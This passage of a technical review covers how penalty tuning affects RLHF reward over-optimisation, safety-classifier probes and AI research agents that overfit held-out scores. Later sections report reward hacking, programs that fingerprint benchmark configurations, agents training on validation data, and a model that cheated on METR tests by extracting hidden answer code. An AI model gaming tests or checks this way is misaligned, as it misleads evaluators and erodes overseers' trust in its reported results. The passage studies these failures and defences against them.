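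Fresh answers from the current policy are much more informative. The covariance formula needs only g and r for each sampled answer, so people can supply g as ratings, and g need not be differentiable. At β = 0.8, where the penalty is already slightly too weak, there is a 12 per cent chance that 100 fresh answers will not include the third answer, which would make a lower β look better. At β = 0.5 that chance is about one in 50,000. Lowering β in small steps and collecting new ratings at each one will therefore usually reveal the mistake before the policy collapses.

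The example also assumes that policy training runs to completion. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that wrong rewards for improbable answers have little effect over a limited period of training. In the paper's simplified model, each answer's contribution to the gradient is proportional to its current probability, so a rare answer gains probability slowly even when the gradient is exact. Stopping early can therefore protect a policy that has a weak KL penalty. But the theorem applies only to answers below a probability threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time, so the guarantee soon becomes useless in a long run.

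### Reward over-optimisation

The table shows what researchers call reward over-optimisation, in which the reward score keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the best-known demonstration in 2022. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reproduces their main figure, which plots scores from the reward model used in training and from a separate reference model against the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original model. The growing gap between the two scores measures how far the policy exploits quirks of the training reward model instead of giving better answers.

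*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Reward models also learn to favour longer answers, because people tend to prefer them. A policy can then raise its score by apologising or padding. These preferences need not lower the reward model's held-out accuracy, since in the validation pairs they may be harmless or even favour the better answers.

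### Does held-out accuracy predict the policy's quality?

Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on held-out preferences. To test whether this accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy, researchers use each of several reward models to improve a language model, then correlate accuracy with the results. Wen et al., Malik et al., Shang et al., and Lai, Huang et al. (2026, *R-Align*) all ran this test.

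| Study | Reward models | Use of the reward | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | best-of-n | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | reinforcement learning | 0.64 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | reinforcement learning | low |
| Lai and colleagues | apparently 7 | reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 for each of 4 language models | reinforcement learning | below 0.4, sometimes negative |

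Accuracy predicts results better for best-of-n sampling than for reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the starting model generates n answers and the reward model picks one. This can make an answer at most n times as likely as before, so the answers stay similar to those used to measure accuracy. Reinforcement learning with a weak penalty has no such limit. In the three-answer example, best-of-16 selects the third answer only 1.6 per cent of the time and achieves an average true value of 0.90, higher than the policy reaches at any β.

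Wen and colleagues created their ten reward models by reversing different shares of the training labels. Each model served as the true standard for the other nine, which gave 90 pairings but far fewer than 90 independent observations. The correlations they found may be higher than the later ones because random label errors mostly make a reward model noisier, whereas real reward models can also have systematic biases that a policy can exploit. Even in this setting, reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to very different policies. Accuracy was more informative when each test prompt had more answers.

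*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion. Of the measures it compared, accuracy best predicted how much people liked the trained models. Those models learned by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. Lai and colleagues point out that the pairs came from a fixed data set, so the experiment did not test what happens when a reward model scores the policy's new answers during training.

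Malik and colleagues found that a low benchmark score roughly predicted poor results, but a high score did not guarantee good ones. Their starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised this to about 60, as long as they suited the policy. Results were worse when the reward model had been trained on a different set of prompts, and much worse when it and the policy came from different base models. Because of these mismatches, some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores failed to improve the policy.

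Lai and colleagues studied generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. Two of these models had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks, but a policy trained with one kept improving while a policy trained with the other collapsed. The reward model used to train the collapsed policy often chose the right answer for a bad reason. In one illustration, a user's presentation has gone badly, and a reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it uses bullet points. A policy can exploit that reason by adding bullet points to every reply.

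A stricter score, which requires both the right choice and sound reasoning, had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 with the policy's performance. These figures are very uncertain because there were only seven judges. A correlation of 0.37 has a 95 per cent interval of about −0.5 to 0.9, and a correlation of 0.95 has one of about 0.7 to 0.99. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, both wrote or compiled the reference reasoning and graded the judges against it. Lai and colleagues had also trained two of the judges to do well on this kind of test.

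Shang and colleagues tested whether some ranking mistakes matter less than others. Their adjusted accuracy ignores a wrong ranking if the rejected answers all score below the policy's average reward, because training is already pushing the policy away from such answers. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4. Giving less weight to improbable answers did not consistently help, although their theory suggested it might. They measured true quality with another reward model, so their correlations do not directly concern human judgments.

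The spread of a reward model's scores also affects how well it trains a policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) separated the effects of accuracy and reward variance, and showed that an accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly if it gives most of the policy's answers similar scores. The formula for β implies the same, because the average reward changes with β at a rate proportional to the variance. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that tests based on individual users' preferences predict policy quality much better than other benchmarks, so part of the problem may be the choice of test questions.

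### More accurate judges, worse policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), the largest recent comparison, found that the more accurate type of reward model usually trained the worse policy. The reward models were judges of creative writing with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. Some reasoned before choosing between two stories, and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons the policy trained by the immediate judge reached a higher peak rating.

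The same mismatch appeared within the training of a single judge. A reasoning judge with four billion weights reached 79.2 per cent held-out accuracy after 250 steps and 82.3 per cent after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better policy. Using held-out accuracy to decide when to stop training the judge would therefore have selected the worse version for training a policy.

Raychev and colleagues rated the policies with a "Gold" evaluator, a language model with 32 billion weights that they had trained on Reddit votes. It agreed with 79 per cent of held-out votes. This evaluator also answers immediately, belongs to the same model family as the judges, and supplied their training labels, so it may share the immediate judges' biases. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the one from the immediate judges' policies in 42, which is close to chance. The two types of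 judge were also trained differently, so the experiment does not show that reasoning itself caused the difference.

They also varied β in five steps from 0.1 to 0.002. The smallest value gave the highest Gold rating. In the data with KL estimates, its rating peaked at 1,122, compared with 357 at β = 0.1. Tuning β on the Gold rating would therefore have weakened the penalty at least to β = 0.002. By the covariance formula, we would expect this if the judge was still mostly right about the policy's new stories, but also if the judge and the Gold evaluator made the same mistakes. A weaker penalty may also have let the policy improve faster within a short training run.

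A separate run at β = 0.02 makes shared mistakes hard to dismiss. It used an immediate judge and a policy with four billion weights each, and 94 per cent of the stories the policy wrote at its highest-rated point began with the same line. The Gold evaluator compares two stories at a time, so it could not penalise this repetition.

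## Tuning penalties in safety classifiers

Like a reward model, a safety classifier has to score inputs unlike its validation data, because people trying to evade it change what they write. But its penalty is much easier to tune, at least when the classifier is a linear probe, the simplest kind in common use. A linear probe is a logistic regression on a language model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes a prompt. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and an offset, and converts the total into a probability that the prompt is harmful. The language model computes the activations anyway, so a probe can screen every message with almost no extra computation.

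### A tuning step for a probe

A probe's training loss is the average of its log-loss over the training prompts. The log-loss is −log p for a harmful prompt and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, where p is the probability of harm that the probe assigns. This loss is convex, so adding a squared penalty with any positive λ gives exactly one set of fitted weights, and the exact hypergradient formula applies.

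Each tuning step takes the current λ and the activations and labels of the training and validation prompts. It fits the weights, solves one linear system and produces a new λ. After tuning, the developer sets the threshold, the score above which the system flags a prompt.

For a probe on a single layer, the linear system is small. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes with between 3,584 and 5,120 weights on 450 prompts. A Hessian with 4,096 rows has about 17 million entries, and an ordinary computer can solve the system in seconds. A probe that reads every layer has a much larger Hessian. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give the example of a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each. The Hessian for that probe would fill about 140 gigabytes, so a developer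 would need conjugate gradient or another approximation.

The penalty is essential when there are more weights than prompts. A probe with 4,096 weights can almost always separate 450 prompts perfectly, however we label them. Without a penalty, its weights would grow without limit during training, and the training loss would have no minimum at which to compute a hypergradient.

Researchers usually fix the penalty or try a few values. Standard software sets it through C, which equals 1/λ when the training loss is a sum over examples. Tsatsos kept the default, C = 1. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) chose C from four values by cross-validation. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), which used a probe to detect false statements by a language model, tried five values from 0.001 to 10. The choice of value changed the ROC AUC by at most 0.8 per cent. So λ may matter little on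 familiar data, but this result does not show how much it matters on unfamiliar data.

No published work seems to tune a safety classifier's penalty by hypergradient, although obscure or unpublished examples may exist. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) has a section on AI safety, but the outer problem there chooses harmful changes to training data rather than penalties.

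### Why log-loss can choose the wrong penalty

A deployed classifier can flag very few harmless prompts without annoying its users. What matters is therefore its recall, the share of harmful prompts it flags, at a fixed false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it flags. Suppose a validation set has 10,000 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, and the system may flag at most 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Two values of λ might give these results:

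| | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm, harmless prompts | 1% for 9,980 and 99% for 20 | 10% for all |
| Probability of harm, harmful prompts | 97% for all | 80% for 95 and 5% for 5 |
| Average log-loss | 0.019 | 0.108 |
| Recall at the permitted false-positive rate | 0% | 95% |

Tuning on log-loss would choose the weak penalty. With that penalty, however, 20 harmless prompts score higher than every harmful one, so the threshold has to be above 99 per cent and the classifier catches no harmful prompts. The strong penalty has a higher log-loss mainly because it gives harmless prompts a 10 per cent probability of harm, which doesn't matter when the threshold is 50 per cent.

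AUC can be misleading in the same way. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested a probe on data sets it had not seen in training. It caught 60 per cent of attacks hidden in material such as emails at a false-positive rate of 3 per cent, but only 21 per cent at a rate of 0.4 per cent. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added an instruction after each prompt before reading the activations. On two of three language models, asking the model to classify the prompt as A or B raised the AUC as much as asking whether it was malicious or benign. Naming the real categories also improved recall at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, though David and Fomin call that measurement noisy.

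Developers of deployed probes train on log-loss and set the threshold by a different measure. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers chose each threshold to minimise a weighted validation error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted 10 times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about security.

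Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that their classifiers refused 0.1 per cent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They also changed the training loss to emphasise the parts of a conversation where the probe is most confident of harm. This makes the loss non-convex, so the fitted weights may depend on their starting values.

### Differentiating recall

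Like accuracy, recall changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. *Implicit Rate-Constrained Optimization of Non-decomposable Objectives* (2021) replaces each yes-or-no count with a smooth curve. If prompt i has score s_i and the threshold is θ, its contribution becomes

σ(τ(s_i − θ))

where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and τ sets how steeply. Averaging this over the harmful prompts gives a smooth recall, and averaging it over the harmless ones gives a smooth false-positive rate.

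When the weights change, the threshold has to move to keep the false-positive rate constant. Differentiating that condition, much as implicit differentiation does for the training gradient, gives the gradient of smooth recall with respect to the weights:

(τ/m) Σ k_i (x_i − x̄)

The sum covers the m harmful validation prompts, x_i lists the activations of prompt i, and k_i is the slope of σ at that prompt's position. The slope is large near the threshold and almost zero elsewhere. The vector x̄ is the average of the harmless prompts' activations, weighted by the same slopes. Increasing recall therefore means separating the harmful and harmless prompts that lie near the threshold. To tune λ on this measure, we replace the validation-loss gradient in the hypergradient formula with the negative of this gradient. The inner problem remains convex.

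The steepness τ is difficult to choose. If τ is 1 and every harmless prompt scores 5 units below the threshold, the true false-positive rate is zero but the smooth one is 0.67 per cent. The threshold would have to rise by almost 2 units, above the scores of some harmful prompts, to bring the smooth rate down to 0.1 per cent. If τ is very large, only a handful of prompts affect the gradient, so it becomes noisy. A weaker penalty also makes all the scores larger, which has the same effect as raising τ, so the search may lower λ without improving the real recall. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation largely prevents this.

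*Scalable Learning of Non-Decomposable Objectives* (2016) uses bounds instead of smooth approximations. To maximise recall at a fixed precision (the share of flags that are correct), it underestimates the number of correct flags and overestimates the number of false ones. The resulting estimate of recall can't be too high on the data used, but it may be far too low. Precision also depends on how common harmful prompts are. With 95 per cent recall and a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate, precision is 99.9 per cent if half of all prompts are harmful, but 8.7 per cent if one in 10,000 is. A classifier that meets a precision target on a balanced validation set may therefore fall far short of it in use.

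### The arithmetic of rare events

We estimate recall at a low false-positive rate from few examples, whatever loss we use for tuning. If a classifier has a true recall of 95 per cent and we test it on 100 harmful prompts, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.95 × 0.05/100), or 2.2 percentage points. With 1,000 prompts, it would be 0.7 points.

Choosing the λ with the best measured recall adds bias to this noise. If 20 values of λ all give a true recall of 95 per cent, the best measured recall will be too high by nearly 4 points on average when the classifiers' mistakes are independent, and by less when they overlap.

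The false-positive rate is also hard to measure precisely. A rate of 0.1 per cent on 10,000 harmless prompts means 10 false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.05 to 0.18 per cent. A developer needs about 100 false alarms, and therefore about 200,000 harmless prompts, to measure a rate of 0.05 per cent with a standard error of a tenth of its value.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that its classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. Treated as a simple count, this has a 95 per cent interval of about 0.23 to 0.59 points. Cunningham and colleagues later ran a new Anthropic system on live traffic for a month and measured a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent. They compare this with the earlier 0.38, but they also give a production refusal rate of 0.073 per cent for a system of the older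 type, and the improvement over that rate is much smaller.

Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts to break the new system (0.005 per thousand), compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older type (0.019 per thousand). With only one event, the 95 per cent interval for the new system extends to 0.028, so chance could explain the difference. More reassuringly, no attack on the new system obtained detailed answers to all eight of the testers' target questions.

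Cunningham and colleagues also used their test set to choose the weights for averaging the probe's score with a second classifier's. The resulting bias is probably small, because the set contained about 7,000 exchanges and equal weights did almost as well.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

More validation examples make the recall estimate less noisy, but only for the kinds of prompt in the validation set. To test probes on other kinds, Fomin collected 105,000 prompts from 18 data sets of attacks and harmless text. Fomin first ran ordinary cross-validation, in which each fold contained prompts from every data set, and then repeated the test leaving one whole data set out of training at a time.

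| Language model | AUC, ordinary cross-validation | AUC, whole data sets left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For the Llama model, the AUC was 0.997 on separate test prompts from the same sources, so a test set used only once would not have revealed the problem. Tuning on validation data from those sources could also improve little. Even a perfect λ could raise the cross-validated AUC by only 0.004, whereas the AUC fell by 0.084 on unfamiliar data sets.

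Many of the data sets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe could do well in ordinary validation by recognising where a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source from the activations 89 per cent of the time. Accuracy on data sets of direct harmful requests fell from 71 per cent when Fomin left only one of them out of training to 45 per cent when all were left out. The Llama probe caught 56 per cent of the attacks in a multilingual collection left out of training. That collection differed from the others in style as well as language, so the result does not isolate the effect of language.

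In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found even larger drops. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless data set. The probes were at least 98 per cent accurate on new prompts from the same data sets, but they caught between 0 and 43 per cent of prompts from two other harmful data sets. When the researchers replaced the harmful content of prompts with something innocent but kept the phrasing, as in asking how to make bread instead of a bomb, the probes classified most of the new prompts as harmful. Rewording the innocent prompts restored most of the accuracy, which suggests that the probes had relied heavily on phrasing.

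Some of these failures may come from the threshold rather than the ranking. On a new data set, a probe can still score harmful prompts above harmless ones but give all of them lower scores than before. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90 per cent of unsafe prompts in one collection, but they caught only 19 to 34 per cent of toxic prompts in another. The AUC there was between 0.67 and 0.84, so the ranking was worse but still much better than chance. At their default threshold, the same probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded alarming. In Fomin's tests, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 between data sets, so no single threshold suits them all, and tuning λ cannot fix this.

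Kramár and colleagues deliberately tested their probes on kinds of input missing from the validation set, which contained only short attacks and ordinary short prompts. The table gives the percentage of attacks each classifier missed. For the last column, a language model disguised each attack.

| Classifier | Short | Long | Several turns | Known evasion methods | Disguised by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
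| Linear probe, averaging over the prompt | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Selected probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

The linear probe's miss rate was 5 percentage points higher than the selected probe's on short attacks and 96 points higher on long ones. The linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a harmful request of 1,000 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes only about 0.1 per cent of the average. The selected probe, which was trained only on short conversations, takes the highest score from short windows of text. Changing λ would not have solved the problem, because a penalty rescales the weights but leaves the averaging in place.

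They also trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the run with the lowest validation loss. This lowered the test loss by a median of 0.003 compared with a typical run, while the best probe design beat the averaging linear probe by 0.039. Another run often did much better on the test data than the chosen one, so validation loss poorly predicted how the runs ranked on unfamiliar inputs.

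Even the results on disguised attacks probably overstate how well the classifiers would stop a determined attacker, because the disguises were fixed in advance and a real attacker can keep trying new ones until one works. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the classifier.

### Tuning on the worst group or on unseen categories

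One way to prepare for unfamiliar inputs is to tune λ on the group of validation prompts with the highest loss, where the groups might be languages or types of harm. If L_g is the validation loss for group g, a smooth version of the highest loss is

(1/η) log Σ exp(ηL_g)

where a larger η puts more emphasis on the worst group. Its hypergradient is a weighted average of the groups' hypergradients, with weights proportional to exp(ηL_g). With a single λ, we need to compute how the fitted weights respond only once, so extra groups add very little computation.

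The worst group is hard to identify when groups are small. If true recall is 95 per cent in each of ten groups and we test it on 100 harmful prompts per group, the lowest measured recall will be about 91 per cent on average. Tuning may then respond to a weakness that is only due to chance. Merging groups that share a language or a topic reduces this noise but hides differences between them.

Worst-group tuning still assumes that every group appears in the training data. To simulate a new kind of harm, the developer has to leave a whole category out of training and compute the validation loss on it. Repeating this for each category gives a form of cross-validation, which requires ten fits per tuning step if there are ten categories.

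A stronger penalty may help or hurt on a new category, depending on what the probe has learned. Suppose weight a responds to harmful content and weight b to phrasing that signals harm only in familiar categories. The training loss is ½(a − 1)² + ½h(b − 1)², where h measures how much the phrasing varies. In a new category the phrasing is irrelevant, so the loss there is ½(a − 1)² + ½hb². Tuning the penalty strength λ on validation data from familiar categories gives λ = 0 for any value of h.

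If h is 0.1, the best λ for the new category is 0.125, which lowers the validation loss there from 0.05 to 0.016. The penalty shrinks b much more than a, because the training loss is flatter in b. If h is 10, the penalty shrinks a faster, and the best λ is about 970, which shrinks both weights almost to zero and effectively disables the probe. Separate penalties could remove b and keep a in both cases, but choosing them requires data from categories where the phrasing is misleading.

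Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested something close to separate penalties. They trained probes to detect deception in role-play and tested them on other kinds of deception. Each probe could use only some of the 100 directions in which the training activations varied most, which is like giving the other directions an infinite penalty. Using labelled examples from the new domain to choose 8 to 15 directions raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.93 for reports about insider trading, and from 0.61 to 0.83 for deliberate underperformance. They call these figures upper bounds because the selection used the new domain's labels. The gain might not carry over to a third domain.

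Keeping the directions of greatest variation performed much worse on both tasks. A single squared penalty also favours those directions, so strengthening it would probably not have produced the same gain. When a language model chose directions from descriptions of what they represented, without labels from the new domain, the AUC reached 0.88 and 0.66.

Fomin tried seven standard remedies for unfamiliar data, including reweighting the data sets and removing directions that identified them. The remedies changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Removing those directions made the probe worse overall, probably because they also carried information about harm. None of the seven tuned λ on left-out data sets, so Fomin did not test whether that would help.

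Such tuning would also rely on few independent observations. In Fomin's collection, recall on the six entirely harmful data sets ranged from 43 to 99 per cent when each was left out, and averaged 73. The standard error of that average is about 9 points, and collecting more prompts from the same six sources would hardly reduce it. Comparisons between values of λ are less noisy, since each value is tested on the same six data sets, but a few unusual categories can still determine which value is chosen. The developer needs at least one further category, not used in fitting or tuning, to measure how well the chosen probe does on a new kind of harm.

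## Systems that search against their own held-out score

Tuning λ by hypergradient adjusts only one number. An AI agent that does the tuning can also rewrite the training code, and it may be able to read the validation data or the scoring program. The agent has more ways to get a good score, so a good score is weaker evidence that the model is good.

### From one penalty to millions

With few settings to tune, even a fairly long search does little to make the held-out score less reliable. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) compared several search methods over 200 evaluations each. Validation results were slightly better than test results throughout, but both improved together. When the methods tuned only hyperparameters, both stopped improving at the same time, which suggests the search had run out of better settings rather than begun to overfit.

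A counting argument shows why the length of the search matters so little here. Suppose a developer allows 1,000 preset values for each penalty. After the search, the developer retrains the model on the training data with the chosen values and a random seed fixed in advance. The validation data can then affect the model only through the choice of values, so one penalty gives at most 1,000 possible models. For p penalties and n validation examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95 per cent margin on accuracy of

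√((p · ln 1000 + ln 40)/(2n))

With 5,000 validation examples, the margins are:

| Penalties | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 4.9 |
| 16 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 83 |

These margins do not depend on the number of search steps. Counting the bits in the hypergradients gave a margin of 58 points for three penalties and 50 steps, because that count covered all the information the search might have used. Rounding the penalties and retraining discards most of that information. This does not help with the 50 million penalties that Lorraine and colleagues tuned, where the bound is meaningless and the network fit all its validation images.

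### Agents that receive only scores

An AI research agent is a language model that writes training code, runs it, reads the result and decides what to change next. It can produce far more kinds of model than a search over penalties, so the table above does not apply to it.

Early agents often failed to submit the best model they had trained. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Kaggle competitions by Toledo and colleagues, which found that choosing each final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because choosing by test score also benefits from luck in the test data.

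Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected that the evaluation procedure was also to blame for the overfitting in earlier work. Agents had reported their own scores, bugs sometimes inflated those scores, and random differences between data splits let worse models win. Their own system split the labelled data once, with 80 per cent for training, 10 per cent for guiding the search and 10 per cent for choosing the final model. A separate program computed the scores, and the agents never saw the labels used for search or final selection. On 30 Kaggle competitions, the average submission beat 81.5 per cent of entries after 24 hours and 83.1 per cent after 72, so the longer search did not make the results worse. They concluded that noisy evaluation rather than memorised data had caused the earlier overfitting.

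*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports a similar result. The gap between the submission with the best validation score and the one with the best test score was a particular problem when attempts shared little information. The paper suggests, but does not test, that this is because independent attempts each design their own validation split, so their scores may not be comparable.

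### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues measured how much an agent's best strategy depends on what it learned from the validation data. They used three kinds of agent, all of them instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus:

1. An explorer edits a training script, trains a model, receives its validation score and tries again, for up to several hundred rounds.
2. A compressor reads the explorer's records and describes the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens.
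3. A reproducer receives only this description and the training data, and writes its own code. It has no access to the validation data, the explorer's code or its records.

Anything the explorer learned from the validation data can therefore reach the reproducer's model only through the short description.

The eight tasks included predicting income from census data, classifying images, generating images and modelling language. Another was reward modelling, in which the explorer trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 160,000 human preferences between pairs of answers. The explorer tuned on the log-loss for 5,000 other pairs, and Bertran and colleagues kept a further 5,000 as a holdout set that no agent could query.

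Validation and holdout scores stayed close on all eight tasks. The explorers set a new best validation score 41 times, and Bertran and colleagues tried to reproduce the model at each of these checkpoints from a short description. With 32-token descriptions, the reproducer's validation score was at most 5 per cent worse in relative terms for 38 of the 41, including all four reward-model checkpoints. The three failures were on image classification. Descriptions of 64 tokens did no better.

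Without a description, a reproducer did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt. In a separate test, an explorer made about 30 non-default choices for a language model. Reproducers matched its performance with a 16-token description but did much worse with an eight-token one.

Regularisation settings take up very little of such a description. One description for CIFAR-10 fitted a network design, a learning rate, a dropout rate of 0.5 and a weight decay of 0.0005 into 63 tokens. Because a description can easily include an overtuned λ, reproducing the result cannot detect overtuning of a single λ. In the one-weight example, a description that includes λ = 0.5 would reproduce the validation loss of 0 exactly, even though λ = 1 is better on fresh data. The evidence that such errors stay small comes from the counting argument.

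Counting all possible descriptions gives a much weaker guarantee. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the margin for a 32-token description is about 20 points. Most 32-token strings are not plausible training strategies, so the true risk is probably far lower, but nobody has worked out how to count only the plausible ones. The guarantee also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

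In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues replaced the explorer's scores with the one-bit Ladder, which reveals only whether a model beat the best so far. They ran each task three times with each kind of feedback. On all eight tasks, holdout performance with the Ladder was as good as with full scores or slightly better. They suggest that the agents mostly chose between strategies that differed enough that a yes or no was enough to choose between them. On the five classification tasks, validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points, which was within the Ladder's margins.

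These explorers had neutral instructions to try a range of approaches and "let the metric decide". On the tasks that needed GPUs, each training run lasted only five to ten minutes. With longer runs, more intricate strategies that are harder to compress might do better.

### Programs that recognise the benchmark

Even an agent that receives only scores can write a program that behaves differently under test. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) asked three language models (Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) to write fast GPU programs for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks. The search scored each program on a few configurations, such as particular problem sizes, and kept it if it beat the best so far. After the search, Gallego tested the best program on a configuration not used in the scoring.

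In 53 runs, the winner was at least 5 per cent faster than the starting program on the scored configurations. In 16 of these (30 per cent), the improvement did not carry over to the new configuration. Gallego calls the main cause fingerprinting. The program identifies the configuration it is running on, then uses highly tuned code for the scored ones and slow or even incorrect code for the rest. The models wrote such programs even though nobody had asked them to game the benchmark.

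Gallego examined all 16 failures. Nine involved code tuned to the scored configurations, two gave wrong answers on the new configuration, and three used methods that suited only the scored data. The last two were improvements that had no effect on the new configuration because the hardware was already at its limit. But four of the apparent successes contained code written for the new configuration, which the task descriptions had accidentally disclosed. When Gallego removed the disclosures and repeated those tasks, the code that depended on them disappeared.

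The very small number of scored configurations helps explain why these agents overfitted while those of Bertran and colleagues did not. Gallego proves that a score can be too high by an amount of order √(k/N), where k is the number of bits of feedback and N is the number of test cases. After ten rounds of one-bit feedback, the 95 per cent margin is larger than the whole range of scores if N is 3, as was typical here, but 3.3 per cent of the range if N is 5,000.

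Gallego deliberately chose new configurations that differed from the scored ones, so the 30 per cent figure reflects both overfitting and a change in conditions. It is also a rough estimate, since it comes from one type of chip and one run for each model and task.

### Agents that can read the validation data

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make their agents overfit. They let the explorers read the validation examples and labels, and told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs". For five tasks, they also used smaller validation sets. CIFAR-10, for example, had 200 validation images instead of 5,000, and a tenth of its labels were wrong.

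On every task, the explorers ended up training on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10 per cent better than the holdout score in relative terms. The holdout score often stopped improving or got worse while the validation score kept rising.

Reproducers without access to the validation data could not match these inflated scores. Bertran and colleagues flagged a checkpoint if the explorer's validation score was more than 5 per cent better than that of a reproducer given a 128-token description. This test flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and six of the other 64, for a sensitivity of 100 per cent and a specificity of 91 per cent. It needs no extra held-out data, but requires a new training run for each checkpoint.

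These figures describe blatant overfitting, and subtler cases could go undetected. If only one checkpoint in 100 were overfitted, about nine out of ten flags would be false alarms at a specificity of 91 per cent. The experiment changed the instructions and the access together, so it does not show what agents with the same access would do under neutral instructions. An agent cannot train on data it cannot read, though, so access was necessary for this kind of overfitting.

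### A score that became hard to read

Some agents also find ways to reach the scorer. In June, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

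The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure makes the estimate too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and counting it as success makes the estimate too high if it could not. Leaving the attempts out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

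METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. More attempts at the same tasks would not have shown what the model could do without cheating.

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehaviour. But it said it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. A low rate of detected misbehaviour is therefore better evidence of good behaviour if developers have not trained the model to lower that rate.

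### Rejecting failures or training against the test

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises a related argument that Matt MacDermott made in 2025. Suppose a developer has many ideas for training an AI, and 10 per cent of them produce an aligned model, one with the goals the developer intended. The developer also has a test that 90 per cent of aligned models pass and 90 per cent of misaligned models fail.

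One option is to train a model, discard it if it fails, and try another idea. Out of 1,000 models, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 would also pass, so a model that passes has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned.

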